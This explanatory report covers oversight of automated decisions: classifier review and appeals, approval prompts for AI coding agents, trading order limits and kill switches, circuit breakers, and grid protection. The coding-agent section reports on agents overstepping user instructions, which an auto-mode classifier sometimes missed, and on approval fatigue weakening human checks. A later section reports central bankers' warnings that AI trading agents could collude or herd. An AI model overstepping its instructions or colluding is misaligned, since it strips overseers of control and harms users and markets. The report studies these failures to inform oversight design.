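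Feeding decisions back into the system can entrench this. As Saketos and colleagues point out, the system learns the right answer only for cases it refers. Suppose the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be correct. The system may then stop referring such answers and never discover that many later ones are wrong. Their method guards against this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy at each level until it has enough reviews. But they also assume that accuracy at each level stays constant. If it falls after the system stops referring cases, no review will reveal the change, so owners also need to check a random sample of the cases the system doesn't refer.

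Appeals bring reviewers some of the errors that an automated system made with high confidence. When a platform tells a user that it has removed a post and the user objects, the case joins a review queue whatever its score was. EU law requires platforms to involve staff in deciding such complaints. A successful appeal can restore the post but cannot undo the harm done while it was down. For example, restoring a post about an election a week after the vote does little good.

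Appeals also depend on users complaining. If users appeal one in ten of those 1,000 wrongful removals, reviewers see 100 cases and about 900 of the posts stay down. Some users don't appeal because they never notice the message, can't write well in the language of the form, or don't expect to win. If these users are concentrated in one community, the platform receives few complaints from it and may conclude that the classifier works well there.

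Appeals are even less likely to bring missed violations to a reviewer, because the author of a violating post that stays up has no reason to appeal. If the post is in a closed group whose members approve of it, probably nobody will report it either.

### AI agents that ask for approval

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask the user to approve an action before they take it, which is the simplest form of per-decision review. The number of people doing this kind of review is growing quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

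Approval requests soon become too numerous to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Thirty-one, including some of those 80, involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

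Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of prompts. The company's August 2026 figures put the approval rate at 97%. An attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

Planted tests are better evidence. A research vendor working for Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

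Developers' own accounts support the same conclusion, though. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. A tool that learned from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's habit as standing permission.

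Developers of these tools have responded by asking users less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design pattern that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much damage an action could do and whether it could be undone. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and sandboxed Claude Code interrupt the user only when an action would cross the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer.

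Anthropic went further with auto mode, which it announced in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and made the default on most individual and team plans in August. The agent can read and edit files within the project without approval. A classifier checks most other actions, and when it blocks one, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. In tests on 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. These are again confident errors, since the user never sees a prompt for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of the developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live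 or security-sensitive code.

Agents do not yet judge when to ask a person reliably enough to replace such rules. On a small set of test cases in *DelegationBench* (2026), models acted correctly about 90% of the time when they already had permission. When they needed to ask for permission, they did so correctly in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on how strictly the researchers scored their questions.

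Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants were asked about every action. Others first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group. These participants had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved what the agent proposed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133.

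The information in an approval prompt also affects how well people judge requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also gave the original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Adding a statement of the combined consequence of the request and those steps lowered the figure to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance. The more informative prompts also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement instead of 16. At that pace, 300 prompts would take nearly three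 hours, so prompts this informative are practical only if the agent seldom requests approval.

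## Order limits and kill switches in trading firms

Trading firms program limits into the software between their algorithms and the exchange, because the price would move before a person could review a doubtful order. The software blocks orders that exceed a limit and sends the rest at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, contains the EU's rules for these limits. Some firms also have a trader approve orders before they go out. According to ESMA, the rules still apply to those firms if an algorithm chose any detail of the order, such as its price or timing.

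### From the algorithm to the exchange

Suppose a fund asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares at about €20 each. The broker's algorithm splits this parent order into 200 child orders of 500 shares and sends them over a day. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five kinds of check, shown here with made-up limits.

| Check | Example limit | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 5% either side of the last price | A bid of €200 a share instead of €20 |
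| Maximum order value | €40,000 | A child order for 2,500 shares |
| Maximum order volume | 3,000 shares | An order for 100,000 shares that a faulty data feed prices at one cent each |
| Message limit | 50 messages a second | A loop that sends and cancels the same order thousands of times |
| Throttle on repeated execution | 250 repetitions | A program that keeps buying after it has filled the parent order |

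The price collar applies both to each order and over a period of time, so the algorithm cannot move far from its starting price in a series of small steps. The message limit counts new orders, changes and cancellations. The throttle is the most drastic control because it disables the trading system until a designated staff member turns it back on.

Firms must count an order towards these limits as soon as they send it. If they waited for the trade to go through, a fast program could send thousands of orders before the first one counted. Firms must also set limits on their overall risk and, before they launch an algorithm, cap the number of securities it can trade, orders it can send, positions it can hold and exchanges it can use.

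The exchange then runs a second set of checks on orders. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires exchanges to run their own price collars and limits on value and volume. ESMA says firms should not rely on the exchange's controls alone.

The US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It focuses less on particular checks and more on what they must achieve. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to keep out orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

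### Slicing a blocked order

A limit on the size of each order doesn't limit the total. If the limit is €40,000, a trader whose €400,000 order is rejected could send ten €40,000 orders instead. An algorithm can do the same by accident, because it is designed to split large orders.

ESMA therefore expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child order. They should also keep a running total of the child orders and stop sending them when the total reaches the size of the parent. In the example, the 201st order of 500 shares would fail this check even though it is no different from the first 200.

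Slicing is often legitimate. The *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading company, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes one such case. In May 2018, a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got one part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as intended on each order, but nothing linked the smaller orders to the original trade.

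### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA distinguishes two kinds of block in its February 2026 briefing. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can send the order anyway. Firms must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. ESMA advises firms to make traders do something deliberate to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details.

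A block that a trader can override depends on the trader recognising the mistake. A trader who has typed the wrong number usually believes it is right, and may simply confirm it when asked. A hard block has to work even when the trader is sure, so traders must not be able to get round it by splitting the order or changing the limit. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one limit on maximum value 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, so that limit wasn't working as a hard block.

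Firms sometimes need to send an order that a hard block has stopped. RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management department verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. Reviewing these orders case by case is feasible because there are so few of them.

### The kill function

When blocks on individual orders aren't enough, a firm can cancel all its unexecuted orders. RTS 6 requires every firm to have this "kill functionality", which must be able to cancel any or all of those orders immediately, at any or all of the exchanges the firm uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would have to stop every program to stop a faulty one.

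Cancelling open orders achieves little if the program immediately sends new ones, so the firm also needs a way to shut down the program. RTS 6 covers this under business continuity, along with a policy on when to use the kill function. Firms must review and test these arrangements every year. ESMA adds that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

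Neither control takes effect until a person or program triggers it. RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds, but it sets no fixed deadline for the firm to respond, requiring only that it act as soon as possible.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router divided parent orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. According to the SEC, the router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped this code when a parent order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg.

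In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, or software setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, that server read the flag in the old way and sent child orders continuously, even after the parent orders were filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back, and lost more than $460 million.

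Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so limits on the size of single orders would probably have let nearly all of them through. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault, but Knight had no such check. Its price cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

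Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the screen displaying the positions didn't show the limits. Senior staff saw the account filling up soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

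Knight's engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million, saving roughly $440 million. The saving might have been somewhat larger, because the failed repair made the fault worse and because small positions are usually cheaper to sell off than large ones. The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss altogether.

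The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in what it called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's order also criticised Knight's response to an earlier mistake in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

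### Citigroup, May 2022

Unlike Knight's software fault, Citigroup's error began with a person. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the total as $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

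The trader checked the size, but a data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the index price. As a result, the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which was the expected number apart from the minus sign. Other fields showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest soft. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

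The FCA traced what happened to the basket.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still available to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The controls stopped more than 90% of the basket, but what remained was hundreds of times larger than the intended trade. The hard block on each stock was set at $2 billion, and the average order in the erroneous basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders were below the limit. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the basket as a whole, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket.

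The selling algorithm also limited the damage, because it was designed to spread sales over the rest of the day. In nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received. A faster algorithm would have left much less time to intervene.

Even so, the sales were enough to move markets. The FCA says they coincided with sharp falls in several European indices. The disciplinary committee of Nasdaq Stockholm (2024) went further and saw no reason to doubt that Citigroup's trader and deficient controls had mainly caused the Nordic falls. Share indices dropped by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, then recovered within minutes. BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reports that turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges during the crash was about five times the average.

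The monitoring team on duty at Citigroup received 284 alerts about the orders and escalated none of them. The team was calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. The trader discovered the mistake at about 9:07 while looking at the desk's risk figures, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts. At the sale's average pace, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

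Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Nasdaq Stockholm fined Citigroup's European company 6 million Swedish kronor. The PRA treated the failures as more serious because it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018. The crash also led to an EU-wide review of firms' order limits, and ESMA based part of its 2026 briefing on that review.

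Within two weeks of the crash, Citigroup set a hard block on baskets above $4 billion for the London desk and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits would have stopped the basket of 2 May, but they could still miss smaller mistakes. An erroneous basket of $3 billion, spread evenly over 349 stocks, would pass both, although it would be more than 50 times the intended trade. The bank also added a block on orders that are too large for a stock's usual daily trading. That might catch some of the basket, but the bank would still depend on a trader reading the warnings to catch the rest.

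### What it costs to stop

Citigroup could have chosen lower limits, but these also stop legitimate trades. One of its controls suspended trading in a stock if the price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. That may well have been sensible then, but nobody reviewed it again until after the crash, when the bank restored the 5% limit. The FCA found that the lower threshold would have suspended more of the erroneous orders.

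Stopping a program also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and normally sells futures against them a moment later, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If a risk manager stops the program between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without that protection, and a 2% fall in their price costs it $1 million. RTS 6 requires firms to have another way to manage such positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

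These costs make people reluctant to press the switch. A needless halt is easy to blame on whoever ordered it, whereas nobody can see the loss that a timely one prevented. Engineers may also believe that they are about to find the fault, as Knight's perhaps did. A firm can make the choice easier by working it out beforehand. If p is the probability that a fault is real, it should stop before investigating when

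p × loss per minute × minutes needed to investigate > (1 − p) × cost of a needless halt

Knight lost an average of $10.2 million a minute, so investigating for five minutes while trading continued would have cost about $51 million if the fault was real. Even if staff thought there was only a 10% chance of a real fault, they should have halted trading before investigating, unless a needless halt would have cost more than about $5.7 million. Nobody at Knight knew the loss per minute at the time, but a firm can estimate the worst case from its own order limits.

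The SEC said that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm can go further and automate the decision. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such automatic shutdown.

When a firm halts its trading, other traders bear some of the cost too. Market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell so that others can trade at any time. When one withdraws, buyers and sellers get worse prices. If prices are already falling fast, several market makers may reach their limits at about the same time, and their withdrawal can deepen the fall. Each firm may have acted prudently, since its limits protect it from its own losses and it cannot see when its competitors are about to stop.

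## Market-wide circuit breakers and trading halts

An exchange can stop everyone from trading at once, which no firm's limits or kill switch can do. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading automatically when prices move too far. During the pause, people can check for news, look for a faulty program, cancel orders they no longer want and raise cash. The market then reopens at a price that reflects what they have decided.

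### How the US halts work

Under current rules, US stock exchanges all halt trading at the same time when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below its previous close. Here are the three levels that apply if the previous close was 6,000.

| Fall | Index level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 5,580 | 15-minute halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | 5,220 | 15-minute halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | 4,800 | Market closes for the day |

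Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, and neither does so after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

A second set of rules covers individual stocks. Each stock has a price band, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the bands are calculated. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%. The band extends 5% above and below this price for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. Low-priced stocks have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

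If a large company's reference price is $25, its shares can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. Unless buyers take the shares offered at that price or sellers cancel their offers within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

The exchange that lists the stock ends the pause with an auction. It collects orders during the pause, then picks the single price at which the most shares can trade. In this made-up example, that price is $23.50.

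| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23.00 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| $23.50 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| $24.00 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |

In continuous trading, a large sell order is filled immediately from whatever bids are available, however low. In an auction after a five-minute pause, it is matched with bids that arrived throughout the pause, so speed matters much less and a person has time to enter an order. If the orders are still badly out of balance, the exchange can extend the pause.

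The 15-second wait keeps most limit states from becoming trading pauses. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a trading day, so roughly nine in ten limit states ended without one. The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. But its report mostly compares event counts with the previous year's, which cannot show how prices would have behaved under narrower or wider bands.

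The bands also miss slow declines, because the reference price follows the market down. A stock that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would stay inside a 5% band and lose about 39% in an hour. The market-wide levels don't have this weakness, because they are measured from a fixed point, the previous close.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Both sets of rules owe their present form to what happened on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The main account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the SEC completed that September after reconstructing the day's events from trading records.

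Markets were already falling because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the algorithm's sales in the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 3,600, even if there were no more lasting buyers than before.

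By 2:45, 13 minutes after the program started, there were too few buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that, by the regulators' figures, investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts in that time, while investors adding to theirs had bought about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the difference, and they don't normally hold large positions for long. The futures fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

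At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the futures exchange, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more buyers came in, and prices stabilised and then rose. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and its algorithm kept selling them until 2:51 while the price recovered.

This is good evidence that the shortage of bids did more damage than the fund's selling alone, since the same program kept running during the recovery. It is weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery, because bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. A person can't assess much in five seconds, so if the pause helped, it was probably by giving trading programs time to submit new bids. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another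 Flash Crash*.

Individual stocks had no equivalent pause to protect them. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically after the sharp price moves, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart them. This left so few bids that some sell orders traded against placeholder quotes that nobody expected to use. More than 20,000 trades were executed at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny a share. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled them.

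A market-wide circuit breaker existed, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

In June 2010, a month after the flash crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any covered stock that moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). One bad trade could trigger that halt, and the trade still stood unless the exchange cancelled it. The price bands, which the SEC describes as a replacement for those first breakers, prevent such trades. The current thresholds for market-wide halts took effect in 2013.

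### Halts that went badly

The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. The S&P 500 fell by around 5% at its lowest, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide breaker.

Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to the basket's value because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the shares in these baskets had not started trading or were halted, so traders couldn't value the funds with confidence and bid much less for them. Some funds fell more than 20% while the shares they held fell far less. Those falls triggered more halts, on average nearly three for each affected security.

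A halt in one security removed information that people needed to price another. The exchanges responded by changing how stocks reopen. The listing exchange now extends a pause when the auction price would be too far from the last reference price. Other exchanges wait for its auction before they resume trading.

China had a worse experience with the breaker it introduced on 1 January 2016. The breaker was tied to the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in the index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both levels on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it hit the 5% level within 15 minutes of the open and the 7% level a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

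The design of China's breaker looks poor in hindsight. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to stop trading until the next day. The first two US levels are six points apart, and the second only brings another 15-minute halt. But the weakening currency was also pushing Chinese share prices down, as was the expectation that large shareholders would sell when a temporary ban on their sales expired. Prices fell by more than another tenth in the rest of January, with no breaker in place.

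The US market-wide levels went unused until March 2020, when the pandemic triggered Level 1 four times in eight trading days.

| Date | When the halt began | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Within five minutes of the open | −7.6% |
| 12 March | Within six minutes of the open | −9.5% |
| 16 March | Almost immediately | −12.0% |
| 18 March | Early afternoon | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted. The breakers may still have worked, because investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a breaker that kept prices from falling would only have delayed the loss. Trading stayed orderly enough that the index never reached Level 2. A working group convened by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and needed no redesign. I give that conclusion less weight because the Federal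 Reserve was announcing emergency measures during the same fortnight, which may also have calmed the market.

### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders do so, their selling causes the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers a halt.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which this happens without anyone panicking. Its investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and both sides adjust their positions continuously as news arrives. In the basic version, a large enough fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

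The closure matters because the optimists have borrowed to buy shares. While the market is open, they can sell a little after each piece of bad news and always repay their loans. They can't sell once it closes, so they must sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before then. The only buyers are the pessimists, and the price has to fall until they are willing to hold the extra shares. Because everybody can foresee this, the price drops faster and becomes more volatile as it nears the trigger, which makes reaching the trigger more likely.

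One of the model's odder results is that the effect is stronger when pessimists are few, as a simplified calculation illustrates. Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90, and the normal price is the average of the two, weighted by wealth. If pessimists own half the wealth, the normal price is $95, and it falls by $5 when they alone set it. If they own a tenth, the normal price is $99, and it falls by $9.

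The model fits China's 7% level well, since reaching it closed the market for the day. It fits a 15-minute halt less well, because a borrower runs much less risk in 15 minutes than overnight.

Empirical tests of whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches have had mixed results. *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2004) studied 27 October 1997, when the New York Stock Exchange halted for half an hour, reopened, and hit a second limit that ended the day's trading. It found signs that traders had hurried to trade before the exchange closed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated towards their daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, where a rush to sell should appear. *On the Magnet Effect of Price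 Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect on the Spanish exchange, where hitting a limit led to a five-minute auction.

One reading is that traders fear long closures but don't much mind short auctions. That would favour the US price bands over China's breaker, but the three markets differ in many other ways too. Any test must also separate the effect of nearing the trigger from the effect of the bad news that brought the price there. The March 2020 halts are of little use for this, because three of the four came so soon after the open that traders had almost no time to rush to trade before them.

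### Overnight trading

US exchanges designed these safeguards for a trading day that ends in the afternoon. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group as the New York Stock Exchange, was due to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, at 9 p.m. New York time on 6 December 2026. Nasdaq and others planned to start the same evening, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trades on existing private venues made up 0.8% of all trading between April and June. With so few orders waiting, a faulty program can move a price much further than it could at noon.

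The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) describes the exchange's overnight session, which opens without an auction and runs until 4 a.m. NYSE Arca will reject market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, so every order must have a price limit. Brokers can also have the exchange block their orders overnight.

The SEC approved the price bands in a separate August decision, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Each stock has two reference prices, its official close and its last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last ordinary-sized trade is at $46, it can trade overnight between $36.80 and $60. Stocks under $15 can get proportionally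 wider bands, because each band must be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1.

Unlike the daytime bands, the overnight bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one doesn't automatically pause trading. The listing exchange can call a halt if it thinks the bands are preventing the market from finding a price, but trading in the stock then stays halted until the overnight session ends. A person rather than a rule therefore decides whether to stop trading, at an hour when fewer people are at work.

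The main objection is that fixed bands can hold a stock at a stale price. Clancy's *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (2026) reports that participants at an SEC roundtable in September said stocks could trade at unrealistic values. If, at 10 p.m., a bidder offered $75 a share for the company in the example, nobody could legally pay more than $60 until 4 a.m. Informed holders would refuse to sell, and anyone who sold without seeing the news could lose $15 a share. A moving reference price would help, but with very few trades, one mistaken order could shift it. In *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), MEMX, another US exchange, suggests a compromise. A handful of heavily traded stocks might get moving reference prices, which an auction would reset after a pause.

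The SEC approved the fixed bands as a first phase, starting with the new session. The exchanges will collect data on overnight trading before they propose permanent rules, so moving bands are still only an idea. In May, NYSE Arca left the question of how trading should resume after a Level 3 halt for a later filing, because "the rest of the day" is less clear when the next session starts at 9 p.m. A further filing on 2 December covers restarting after failures of the systems that combine the exchanges' price data, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026).

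### AI trading agents

The Bank of England is considering whether AI agents will need their own market-wide safeguards. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She is concerned that many agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and amplify a market fall, even if each firm had tested its own agent properly.

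The Bank of England is experimenting with simulated markets, alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which design features of AI trading agents lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

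Neither speech created a rule. Existing breakers would catch a crash caused by AI agents, because price moves trigger them regardless of who is trading. A guardrail aimed only at agents could act earlier and leave other traders free to buy, but the exchange would have to know, before prices collapsed, which orders came from agents and what counted as faulty behaviour. Collusion is harder still to catch with a price trigger, because agents that kept the gap between buying and selling prices too wide could cost investors money every day without moving any price far enough to cause a halt.

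## Automatic protection in power grids

Market circuit breakers are named after switches in the power grid that can interrupt very large currents. A protection relay signals the switch to open. An exchange can pause trading for 15 minutes while people think, but a short circuit can wreck equipment in a fraction of a second, so grid engineers plan the response before a fault and review it afterward.

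### From the fault to the open breaker

When lightning strikes a 345,000-volt line, current can jump from a wire to the steel tower. This fault makes the voltage nearby collapse and the current rise to several times its normal level. Many long lines have a distance relay, which continuously divides the voltage by the current to calculate the impedance. During a fault, the impedance is roughly proportional to the length of wire between the relay and the fault.

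In a made-up example, the whole line has an impedance of 40 ohms, and an engineer has set the relay to trip, meaning to signal the breaker to open, at anything below 32 ohms. Normally the relay measures 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, or 200 ohms. When lightning strikes halfway along the line, the relay measures 100,000 volts and 5,000 amperes, or 20 ohms, so it trips.

These are typical times on a high-voltage line.

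| Time after the fault begins | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–30 milliseconds | The relay detects the fault and signals the breaker |
| 50–100 milliseconds | The breaker interrupts the current |
| 0.3–0.5 seconds | A backup relay trips if the fault is still there |
| 5–10 minutes | Control-room software completes its next routine check of the grid |

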